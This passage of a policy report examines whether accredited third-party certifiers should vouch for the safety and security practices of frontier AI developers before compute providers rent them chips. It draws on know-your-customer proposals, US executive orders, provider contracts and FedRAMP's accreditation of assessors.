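# Third-party certifiers between compute providers and AI developers

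## What the certifier would do and why compute providers might want one

A third-party certifier is an outside organisation that checks whether a company meets a published standard and, if it does, issues a certificate that others can rely on without repeating the check. Such certifiers already work in food, electrical goods and cloud computing. They could also check the companies that train the most capable AI models, and a natural time to do so is when those companies rent computers.

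Training a large model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Many AI developers rent these chips from compute providers, which supply data-centre computing power. The few very large providers, called hyperscalers, include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some of them also build AI models. A provider could refuse access to a large block of chips until the developer shows a valid certificate of safe and secure practice. A contract term or legal rule that makes access depend on such a certificate is called a compute condition.

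Organic eggs illustrate four certification terms that are easy to confuse. A farmer's declaration that her hens eat organic feed and go outdoors is an attestation. An inspector then makes an assessment by visiting the farm, looking at the hens and checking the feed invoices. A certification body reads the inspector's report and decides whether the farm may use the organic label, and this decision is the certification. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture has already accredited the certification body, which means it has found the body competent and impartial. The officials who granted the accreditation evaluated the certification body and may never have seen the farm.

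The Department of Agriculture also writes the organic rules, which makes it the scheme owner. The shopper is the relying party because she acts on the label without ever seeing an invoice. A certifier that only reads a farmer's paperwork checks less thoroughly than one that visits the farm unannounced. An assurance level is a grade that shows the buyer how thorough the check was.

### One attestation from start to finish

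Suppose a developer wants to rent 60,000 chips for three months. It states in writing that no single employee can copy its model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and that, before releasing the model, it will test whether the model can help someone with biological weapons. The provider has no good way to tell whether either statement is true.

The developer therefore takes the attestation to an assessor and allows an inspection. The assessor reads access logs and test results, talks to the security staff, and may try to copy a file it shouldn't be able to copy. It sees a lot but still depends on the developer to produce the right records. A certifier, often the same organisation as the assessor, then decides whether the findings satisfy the scheme's rules.

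The provider receives a certificate of about a page that lists the developer's name, the standard, the assurance level, the dates and the certifier. It checks that the certifier's accreditation is valid and that the certificate covers the training run in question, then releases the chips without seeing any of the logs.

The assessor, in turn, does not see the data centre's bills or power consumption, so a developer could obtain a certificate for one training run and carry out another. Only the provider could notice this, so a workable scheme needs both the assessor's knowledge and the provider's. Most of the work on the provider's part predates discussion of certifiers.

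### Four roles for a provider

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud companies establish the identity of anyone using very large amounts of compute. They borrowed the idea from banking, where banks must identify clients before moving their money. They called the provider "a natural checkpoint" for any future rule that applies above a set amount of compute.

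*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) later gave a fuller account, with four roles for compute providers. As a *securer*, the provider protects the buildings, hardware and network from people who want to steal a model. As a *record keeper*, it holds information about who used how much compute. As a *verifier*, it actively checks, for example, whether a customer's job matches what the customer declared. As an *enforcer*, it limits or cuts off compute for a customer that breaks the rules. Airlines already do something close to this when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

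Some of these roles are much easier than others. Providers already keep most of the records for billing, and they can close an account whenever they have the right to. Security is harder. Heim and colleagues thought that a careful provider and a careful customer together could probably hold off opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group. The provider also controls only part of the defence, because the customer manages its own staff, passwords and software. A certifier would help with the verifier's role, which depends on what a provider can see.

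### What a provider can see

Compute providers can see who is paying them from the names, payment details and internet addresses they collect. A determined customer can fake much of this, but very few customers can afford a frontier training run, so a provider can investigate each of them closely, including who ultimately owns the company, as banks do with risky clients.

It can also work out how much compute a customer has had. The simplest method needs only billing data:

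operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of use × utilisation

Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in US policy at the time, would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, the share of their theoretical peak that chips reach in practice. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format usual for training, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so 60,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. The estimate is therefore somewhat high, and about 40,000 chips would be enough. With either number, the provider knows which few customers to watch.

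The sum is only an upper limit, because the same chips could have spent those 90 days on a hundred small experiments, or on answering users' questions with a finished model. Telling these uses apart is called workload classification. A large training run in 2024 was recognisable because tens of thousands of chips worked at a fairly constant rate, passed data among themselves in regular ways and exchanged little with the outside internet. Providers told the researchers in interviews that they often measure such activity already, to tune their services.

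Heim and colleagues cited classifiers, trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs, that distinguished AI jobs across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. They were rightly wary of that figure. The people who built such datasets had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator. A customer can also disguise a training run, which makes it somewhat less efficient, or split it among several providers so that none of them sees the whole run.

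### What it can't see

A compute provider does not see its customer's code or data, so it cannot tell which data went into a model, what the model's architecture is, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test and what the result was. Heim and colleagues considered letting providers look but called that "not acceptable", because providers access customer data only with permission, under a legal order or to repair a fault. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features, may eventually give providers some of this information by letting a customer prove one fact about a job while hiding the rest.

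Measurements from a data centre cannot show some of what matters, such as whether anyone at the developer has the authority to stop a run after a bad test result, how many people can access the weights, and whether anybody reviews the list of those people. *Governing Through the Cloud* is mostly about workloads and offers no method for checking such internal safeguards. The need to check them is probably the best reason to send in a person who can read documents and ask questions.

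The paper by Heim and colleagues leaves room for a certifier's certificate. In discussing record keeping, they expected that providers would have to ensure that large customers "have the necessary certifications and safeguards in place". They listed checking whether a deployed system "has an adequate license or certification" among the verifier's tasks. They also suggested that a provider could withhold compute until the developer supplies "proof that they have appropriately notified the government of a threshold-exceeding training run", and that regulators could make the release of compute conditional on any legally required approvals.

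These brief remarks come from different parts of a long paper and concern different kinds of documents. Proof of notification shows only that a developer told the government something, a licence records a government's permission, and a certificate would record that somebody competent had examined the evidence. The paper does not specify who would issue a certificate or what the examination would involve.

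A certifier would give a compute provider answers on matters it cannot inspect, without the provider having to demand access that its customers would refuse. The provider also wouldn't need to hire its own specialists in biological weapons tests or insider theft. A developer that rents from three providers could show each the same certificate instead of going through three examinations. If a provider has invested in the developer or competes with it, an outsider's finding would also be easier to believe than the provider's own.

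However, a provider that asks for a certificate when its competitors don't may lose customers, including very large ones that want 60,000 chips. Public rules that bind every provider would remove that worry, and such rules seemed to be on their way when Heim and colleagues wrote.

### What became of the federal policy

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, in October 2023. It called for developers to report large training runs to the federal government, along with how they protected model weights and the results of their safety tests. Compute providers were to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

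The Department of Commerce (2024) then proposed a rule to carry out the providers' part. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency in charge of export controls, the rule would require US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run Customer Identification Programs and collect know-your-customer information. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* also had a separate section on reporting large AI training runs.

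President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Commerce had not finalized the rule by then. The rule's duty to report training runs came from that order, so it lost its legal basis. The duty to identify foreign customers rests on an earlier order, Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed in January 2021 at the end of his first term.

Even in full force, the order's reporting requirements would have been limited. Providers would have reported only on foreign customers, touching on those customers' training and cybersecurity practices. Developers would have reported on their own security and testing, but Heim and colleagues pointed out that the order specified no way to verify those reports. The revocation did remove the federal notification that a provider might have asked to see. A private certificate doesn't depend on a federal order, so it could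 still serve that purpose if somebody is willing to ask for one.

### What providers ask for now

As of December 2026, no compute provider appears to require a safety certificate from the developers who rent its chips. The three biggest American providers prohibit certain uses in their standard terms, but they don't require a developer to demonstrate anything about its safety practices before a training run starts. The acceptable use policy of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, dates from July 2021 and bans illegal activity, incitement to violence, and attacks on computer systems, among other things. Google has a similar list for its cloud, and Microsoft adds a code of conduct for customers who use its AI services.

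Two documents come a little closer. AWS's Responsible AI Policy of January 2025 lets it ask customers for information about their intended uses and their compliance with the policy. This resembles attestation on request, but the policy covers Amazon's AI and machine learning services and does not clearly extend to a developer renting bare chips. Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last modified in July 2026, requires customers who want certain advanced AI features to agree first that Google may store prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and review them for misuse. Google therefore puts a safety condition on access to some of its own AI, but it has not attached a comparable condition to the compute other companies use to train theirs.

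Amazon could add a certification requirement to its standard terms without much trouble. Its AWS customer agreement, updated in June 2026, allows it to change the terms by posting a new version, suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk to third parties, and end the relationship for any reason on 30 days' notice.

Large developers negotiate their own contracts, though, and some of those are public. CoreWeave, a provider that specialises in AI computing, signed a *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI in May 2025 and later filed it with the US securities regulator. The agreement bars CoreWeave from looking at OpenAI's data unless the law compels it to. CoreWeave may collect operating statistics such as uptime and capacity utilisation, but only to run the service, and only if nobody could use them to discover OpenAI's data or confidential information. It is doubtful that these terms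 would let CoreWeave run a workload classifier, so a contract may stop a provider from using even the information it can technically observe.

CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI limits enforcement even more. In its public *Acceptable Use Policy*, CoreWeave reserves the right to act against uses it judges unacceptable, but it gave up most of that right with OpenAI. If OpenAI breaks the policy, CoreWeave can claim compensation for the legal claims that result, but it cannot terminate the contract for that reason, and misuse is not among the grounds for suspension. The public copy of the contract omits some passages and lists the attached policies only by title, so an unpublished safety condition is possible, though one would fit poorly with the published terms. CoreWeave did keep the right to suspend service when a regulator with authority over the company makes a legally binding demand. A condition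 on the compute CoreWeave supplies to OpenAI would therefore have to come from a public authority or from a renegotiation in which OpenAI agreed to it.

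## Choosing who judges the developer: the provider, a certifier or the state

Anyone who imposes a compute condition has to decide who judges whether a developer has met it. A provider could rely on its own safety staff, an accredited private certifier, a government body, or a standards body that developers set up themselves. In the United States, the federal government has had a voluntary review of AI models since summer 2026, and three leading developers are planning a standards body.

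### The provider's own safety team

In the simplest arrangement, the provider's own staff, rather than a certifier, would read the developer's evidence and decide whether to release the chips. They could start almost at once, because the provider already has a contract with the developer and controls the hardware, and nobody would need to pass a law or found an organisation first. If the developer changed its plans halfway through a training run, the same staff could reassess the case within days.

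Hyperscalers employ large security teams, which could probably judge whether a single employee can copy a developer's model weights. Judging a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is harder. It takes people who know the biology and people who know how to draw out abilities that a model doesn't show in ordinary use. The providers most likely to employ both build advanced models themselves, so they compete with the developer. CoreWeave has no such model and would have to hire most of these people.

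### What the largest providers own and sell

In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's links with Anthropic as examples of close ties. Such ties have since become more numerous and now overlap. The table gives positions that the companies announced or court filings revealed up to the end of 2025. The developers have raised more money since, so the percentages will have changed.

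| Provider | Its own models | Stakes in other developers | Compute it sells to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | About 14% of Anthropic | Up to a million of Google's own AI chips for Anthropic; some cloud capacity for OpenAI |
| Microsoft | MAI | About 27% of OpenAI; up to $5 billion pledged to Anthropic | OpenAI has committed to buy $250 billion more, and Anthropic $30 billion |
| Amazon | Nova | $8 billion invested in Anthropic | Large data centres for Anthropic; $38 billion over seven years for OpenAI |

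Each of the three companies builds models, has invested in at least one other developer, and sells compute to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft is OpenAI's shareholder, supplier and competitor.

A provider without its own models can have these ties too. By September 2025, OpenAI had agreed to pay CoreWeave up to $22.4 billion, a very large sum for a company of CoreWeave's size, and CoreWeave had agreed to issue OpenAI $350 million of its shares. Although CoreWeave has little reason to steal OpenAI's ideas, it has a strong reason to keep OpenAI happy.

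### Rivalry and leniency

These ties create two dangers. One is that the provider harms a competitor. To show that its practices are safe, a developer might give the provider unreleased test results, a list of the people with access to the weights, and the dates of its next training run. Google's Gemini team would find this information useful. Google could forbid its reviewers to talk to the Gemini team, but Anthropic would have no good way to check that they obeyed.

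The provider could also obstruct the developer. Its reviewer might delay a 90-day training run for three weeks by repeatedly asking for more documents, and each request would look reasonable.

The other danger is that the provider is lenient with a developer it profits from. Amazon's contract with OpenAI is worth about $5.4 billion a year on average, and a refusal would put some of that at risk. A provider that owns shares in the developer has even more to lose. In October 2025 Microsoft valued its stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion, so a bad finding that reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth would have cut the value of that stake by about $13.5 billion. Heim and colleagues, who want providers to help police their customers, warned that providers and developers may have strong incentives to collude.

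Leniency is probably a more serious problem than unfair delay. A developer that is unfairly delayed will complain, and may have another provider to turn to. Nobody complains when a provider approves a developer it should have refused, because the people who would be harmed don't know the review took place.

### What a private certifier would cure

Of the three, a certifier best protects the developer's secrets, because the test results and access lists stay with the certifier. It has to keep those secrets too, but it has no model of its own that they could help improve.

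Obstruction by providers is harder to prevent. A provider could no longer use a safety review, the most respectable excuse, to delay a rival that holds a valid certificate, but it could still charge the rival more, deliver late or decline the business.

A certifier only partly solves the problem of leniency. The provider no longer decides whether the developer's practices are good enough, but it still decides how to act on the certifier's judgment. It could accept an expired certificate, or fail to notice that a training run is much larger than the one the certificate describes. A public register of certificates would help, since outsiders could then see when a developer kept training after its certificate had lapsed. If the developer pays the certifier, some of the pressure towards leniency also moves from the provider to the certifier.

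These arrangements work differently for a company that trains on its own chips. When Google trains Gemini in its own data centres, it is both provider and developer, so it would be imposing any compute condition on itself. Heim and colleagues wanted their rules to cover such cases, so that an AI company could not escape them by calling its compute internal. A certificate could still matter in these cases if a regulator, an insurer or the public relied on it.

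A certifier needs the same kinds of specialists in biology, model testing and security as a provider's team, but it can spread their cost over many clients. It can also pay them more than a government normally would. These specialists are scarce, and how fast a certifier can work depends on how many it can find.

A certifier would also need deep access to the developer. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for outside teams with "employee-like access" to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. Under both proposals, outsiders would work inside the developer to check it, much as a certifier's assessor would.

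A private certifier's main weakness is that it cannot force anyone to act. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The missing tools she listed included ways to tell outside parties about a failed check and a duty to fix what the check found. A compute condition would supply something like both, because the provider would learn that the developer had no certificate and could withhold chips until the developer got one.

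### How many reviews a certificate saves

The usual argument for certificates is that they avoid duplicated work. If five providers each reviewed the same six developers, they would carry out 30 reviews. A single certifier would carry out six, and all five providers could look up the results.

Thirty is the upper limit, though, because many of these pairs do no business with each other. Suppose instead that one developer rents from all five providers, one from three, two from two each and one from a single provider, while the last trains entirely on its own chips. The number of reviews is then

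5 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 13

Five certificates would replace the reviews, since the sixth developer has no outside provider to show one to. The saving falls from 24 reviews to eight.

Whether a certifier saves money depends on how many providers each developer uses. The developers here that rent compute use an average of 13 ÷ 5 = 2.6 providers, so certification is more expensive overall if it costs more than 2.6 times as much as one provider's review. It might well cost that much, because a certifier with deep access would do a more thorough job. OpenAI, which rents from at least four providers, would save a lot by reusing a certificate, but a developer with one provider would save nothing. The calculation leaves out the work each provider must still do to match a certificate to a training run.

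One advantage of duplicated reviews is that a second reviewer may catch what the first one missed. Suppose each review independently has a 50% chance of finding a serious flaw. If three providers review a developer, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, compared with 50% for a single certifier.

However, the developer may need only one provider with enough chips, and the chance that at least one of the three misses the flaw is also 87.5%. Unless providers tell each other about refusals, which competition law may restrict, a developer with a serious flaw is more likely to get its chips when three providers review it separately than when one certifier does. In practice, the three would read many of the same documents and miss many of the same things, which would bring both figures closer to 50%.

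The duplication argument is weaker than the comparison of 30 with six suggests, and it is strongest for the largest developers. The case for a certifier rests more on the conflicts of interest. A certifier's mistake would affect every provider at once, so a certifier has to be more careful than any single reviewer it replaces.

### The federal review

A government body would have no shares in a developer and no chips to sell. It could use classified knowledge of how foreign spies steal models and, if the law allowed, compel a company to admit inspectors. These are strong reasons to give the job to the state, and the federal government has taken on a small part of it.

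President Trump signed the order behind the federal review on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after calling off a ceremony for an earlier version. An outline of that version included a request for 90 days of access to new models before their release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. The signed order cut this to 30 days.

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the review is voluntary. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark for how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before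 releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework and took about that long. On 3 August the White House announced that it was final but did not publish the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) described it in *The Many Open Questions* as a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

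The secrecy worries groups that rarely agree. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, asked the president in an open letter to release the framework. They argued that rules known only to the largest AI companies would disadvantage smaller developers and make it easier for the large companies to capture the regulator.

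A government might also use a safety review to punish a company for unrelated reasons. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the NSA director's discretion a "dangerous precedent" in an interview for *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). He thought the government could use the policy against a company it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. That power would be greater if the same officials could also cut off a developer's compute. A private certifier can be biased too, but a developer can usually find another one.

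As it stands, the federal review would be of little use to a compute provider. It takes place shortly before a model's release, after the model has been trained. The order covers only hacking ability, so it would miss a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping with biological weapons. It also doesn't address how developers should protect their weights. The benchmark is classified, so a provider has no public result to look up. The order states that it authorises no compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model, so a federal condition on compute would need a different legal basis.

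Officials seem content to leave much of the remaining work to private auditors. State lawmakers have also turned to them, and six companies have told the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledge is voluntary, and Microsoft and Amazon, two of the three largest cloud providers, are not part of it. Both attended the September lunch where the other companies agreed to the underlying accord, but neither signed it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*).

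### An industry standards body

The last candidate is a body that would belong to the developers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would vet the most advanced models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules.

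By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised Trump against it, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two. The three had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. They then decided to go ahead without the government, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

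李's Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, describes the plan in detail. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises. It would also set up a system for qualifying independent auditors.

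The founders had not settled whether the authority would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some people in the working group doubted that it had the resources for the job.

The best argument for an industry body is expertise. The people who train the largest models know which tests are informative and which are easy to game, and they could revise a standard within weeks if a new model made it obsolete. The Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, already supports the development of standards and shares information about risks. Its stated mandates do not include judging whether members follow the standards, so the new authority would fill a gap if it did that.

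However, the planned authority would lack the government backing that gives FINRA its power. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves its rules. The planned authority's founders have not said how it would enforce anything. 李 reported that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations.

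Compute providers could fill that gap by refusing chips to developers that fail the authority's standards. The standards would then be nearly compulsory, even though no legislature had voted for them. Some people in the industry already fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models who have little say in its rules.

Google would be in a particularly awkward position because it would help write the standard, train models under it, sell compute to other developers under it, and own part of Anthropic, another founder. Elon Musk has suggested a more direct form of industry judgment, in which rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. The testers would be competent, but they would also get an early look at a competitor's work, which a certifier is supposed to prevent.

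The same few experts would be in demand under nearly every arrangement. The possible scientific advisers 李 named for the new authority included Beth Barnes, who runs the independent evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. It is unclear whether anyone had approached them. If one person can plausibly serve the government's testers, the industry's standards body and a developer's foundation, an independent certifier will struggle to find staff with no ties to the companies it examines.

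A private certifier still looks like the best judge for a compute condition, provided that someone else oversees it. Developers' engineers could help draft the technical tests, and the government could handle the parts that need classified information. The planned authority's wish to qualify auditors is harder to accept, because three developers would then decide which organisations are fit to examine them. A compute provider that relied on the resulting certificates would still be trusting the developers. A body with no stake in any developer should qualify the auditors instead.

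## How FedRAMP and ISO schemes accredit their assessors

American government agencies already rely on private firms to examine the cloud services they buy, through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The government created FedRAMP in 2011 because agencies were each vetting the same services separately. Now an assessor examines a service and every agency can reuse the findings. A separate accreditation body decides which firms are competent to assess, so the cloud companies have no say in that decision.

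The international ISO standards divide the work in much the same way, and one of them covers AI. CMMC, the Pentagon's scheme for its suppliers, shows what can happen when there are too few assessors.

### From a list of safeguards to an agency's approval

A company that wants to sell an online document editor to the Department of Agriculture first has to know which safeguards it needs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a catalogue of safeguards, called controls, in SP 800-53. One control covers how staff prove their identity when they log in, and another covers how the company handles a break-in. FedRAMP, part of the General Services Administration (GSA), selects the controls that matter for cloud services and adds rules of its own.

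The company then hires and pays an assessor from FedRAMP's public list. According to FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services*, this arrangement reduces the cost to taxpayers but gives assessors a reason to please their clients.

The assessor performs verification, which checks whether the company has put in place the safeguards it described, and validation, which checks whether they work. If the company's documents describe a firewall that blocks certain traffic, the assessor inspects the firewall's settings and then tests whether it blocks that traffic. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to examine the safeguards directly, including the underlying code where appropriate, rather than review only documents or screenshots. FedRAMP also advises them to question the company's engineers and then check the answers through their own research.

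The assessor writes a short summary of its findings for each requirement and an overall summary that includes failures and disputes. The company packages these summaries with its own record of security decisions. It may change their layout but not their meaning, and the assessor has to check that the meaning is unchanged.

Under FedRAMP, only the company can apply for certification. FedRAMP used to let assessors apply for their clients, but stopped because this caused confusion about who was responsible for the application (FedRAMP, 2026). The company is now responsible for everything in the application, including the parts its assessor supplied. A compute scheme could copy this rule so that a developer couldn't blame its assessor for a false attestation.

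FedRAMP reviews the package and grants the certification. The Department of Agriculture must still decide whether to use the editor, a decision called an authorization to operate. Under the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* title, the department must presume the FedRAMP assessment is adequate for that decision. The agency rules of FedRAMP (2026) bar it from demanding further security evidence unless the head of the agency, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. Without that limit, agencies could go back to vetting every service separately.

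FedRAMP used to call its own approval an "authorization", as agencies call theirs. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that many people inside and outside government took this to mean that the whole federal government had accepted the risk of using a service. FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification", and only agencies authorise the use of a service.

### How A2LA accredits and removes assessors

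The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a non-profit, accredits FedRAMP's assessors, and it kept this role when FedRAMP rewrote its rules in 2026. An assessor must belong to A2LA's programme for cybersecurity inspection bodies and comply with R311, a document that A2LA publishes and enforces. FedRAMP then adds its own approval, called recognition, and accepts assessments only from the few dozen firms that have it.

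Under the recognition rules of FedRAMP (2026), A2LA checks each assessor every year and fully reassesses it at least every two years. When A2LA finds a fault, the assessor has 75 days to correct it. If the assessor takes longer, FedRAMP marks it as "In Remediation" in its public marketplace and the assessor must submit a corrective action plan. FedRAMP withdraws recognition as soon as A2LA reports that an accreditation has lapsed. FedRAMP can also revoke recognition itself, and an assessor whose recognition has been revoked twice can never regain it.

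Other rules protect the assessor's independence. A firm may not assess a service within two years of advising the company on it. It must report any foreign ownership or influence every year, and any change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours.

Each firm must also complete at least two assessments every two years, so that it doesn't keep its recognition without practising. This rule would need adjusting for AI. If six developers each needed one assessment a year, they would provide 12 assessments every two years, enough for only six firms to keep their recognition. A scheme with so few clients could count practice assessments or work on related security audits towards the minimum.

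Accreditation hasn't guaranteed good work. At a meeting in the 2024 fiscal year, FedRAMP told assessors that their documents had persistent problems with quality and with the accuracy and completeness of testing, which forced companies to resubmit security packages several times. The assessors in turn complained about the cost of training junior staff.

FedRAMP and A2LA then proposed a compromise in response to complaints about poor work. Penetration testers, who try to break into a system to find its weaknesses, would have to pass a practical exam on a simulated network. In return, the annual training requirement would fall from 32 hours to 24, and junior assessors would no longer need professional certificates. The remaining training would focus on the topics that assessors most often got wrong.

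### A review that lasted almost five years

The most troubling FedRAMP case involves GCC High, a group of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reconstructed the case from internal documents and interviews. The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an outside assessment, and FedRAMP received it for review that April.

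FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. Over three years they spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with the company without getting the detail they wanted. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023 and restarted it the following summer. The new team managed to examine only two of the product's many services and reported a "lack of confidence" in assessing its overall security.

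FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024 but warned agencies about unknown risks. Its rules had let agencies use the product during the review, and by then so many depended on it that refusing approval seemed impractical.

Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors that Microsoft had hired, admitted privately in 2020 that they could hardly get the information needed for a proper assessment, according to a former FedRAMP reviewer. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence what they were unwilling to write in official reports. It later put Kratos on a corrective action plan because it thought the firm should push Microsoft harder.

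Kratos disagreed with that action and denies it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, blamed the problem on the lack of a standard for the diagrams.

Bergin also argued that FedRAMP should accept the answers of assessors it had approved. He had a point, because a certificate saves little work if the scheme owner repeats the assessment. But accreditation only shows that a firm is generally competent, not that it obtained enough evidence from a particular client, so the scheme owner still needs to examine some assessments closely.

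The case also suggests that a compute provider shouldn't release chips while an assessment is under way. By the time the assessor objected, the developer would have a half-trained model and the provider would have months of revenue at stake.

### What the 2026 rules changed

FedRAMP's board has since narrowed the programme's job by letting the final review focus on whether agencies have the information they need to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate all risk (FedRAMP, 2025). The GSA told ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". With roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, FedRAMP has little capacity to do much more.

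An agency with good security staff can use this kind of certificate because it can read the package and judge the risk itself. A compute provider that never sees the evidence can't do that, so a compute certificate would have to include the risk judgment that FedRAMP now leaves to agencies.

The Consolidated Rules for 2026, which FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June, also renamed the assessors from "third-party assessment organizations" (3PAOs) to "independent assessment services". The old name had been in use since 2011, when the White House told FedRAMP in a memorandum to set up a programme of independent assessments.

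FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* says the new name comes from the FedRAMP Authorization Act. The Act makes FedRAMP responsible for assessing cloud services but allows it to use an "independent assessment service" to check companies' evidence. In practice, outside firms do nearly all the assessing, and FedRAMP describes assessment by its own staff as extremely rare.

The new rules also replace the old Low, Moderate and High levels with four classes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that Classes B, C and D correspond to the old levels, while Class A is a temporary grade for companies that plan to seek a higher class. A Class A applicant can reuse a recent private audit instead of getting a new FedRAMP assessment. Agencies shouldn't use a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the company is actively seeking a higher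 class.

### How much automation replaces

FedRAMP has two routes to certification. The older one, Rev5, is based on NIST's controls and will close to new applications in June 2027. The newer one, 20x, uses Key Security Indicators, which describe outcomes such as restricting network traffic or logging changes. Companies demonstrate many of these outcomes with software that continually checks their systems.

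Class B companies should have at least one automated check for each indicator, Class C companies must have two, and Class D companies must have four. In the seven days before applying, a company must confirm that its package is accurate. Companies in these three classes also need an independent assessment from the previous three months. If the assessment is between three and nine months old, the assessor can update it by reviewing what has changed.

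Under either route, assessors no longer have to write a separate assessment plan and report, but they still write the summaries in the package and have to test the automated checks. For example, a program might check every hour that all administrators log in with two forms of identification. The assessor might read the code and discover that it leaves out contractors' accounts, so the program would report success while the system remained exposed.

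Automation has therefore replaced much of the paperwork but little of the assessor's judgment. If anything, assessors now have more to do. In an earlier ProPublica article, Kratos described its work as determining "if security controls are documented accurately", but the 2026 rules require assessors to test whether the controls work.

Assessors are still learning how to do 20x assessments. FedRAMP (2026) reviewed the second 20x pilot, which drew 14 qualifying submissions, and found that reviews went faster when assessors had examined the code of the automated checks. It also found that assessors were unsure how deeply and widely to test.

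The new route is much faster than the GCC High review, though the comparison overstates its advantage because the first pilot covered only low-risk services. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, companies could submit complete packages from 30 May 2025, and FedRAMP granted the first authorisations in late July. Demand was greater than FedRAMP expected, and it completed reviews of only 13 of the 26 packages it received.

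The cost of a FedRAMP authorisation varies more than the time it takes. In January 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported cost estimates ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. FedRAMP (2026) proposed in January that everyone in its marketplace, including assessors, publish basic prices.

Perplexity, an AI company, was the first company to obtain a Class C certification under the full 20x rules, in the autumn of 2026. Its independent assessor was the cybersecurity firm 360 Advanced (360 Advanced, 2026). *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT holds a Class C certification from the pilot, and that Anthropic is among the companies behind nearly 100 products that have started the process.

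AI developers are already used to accredited assessors. But a FedRAMP certificate for ChatGPT covers how the service protects government data, not how OpenAI trains its models or what those models could help someone do.

### The ISO chain

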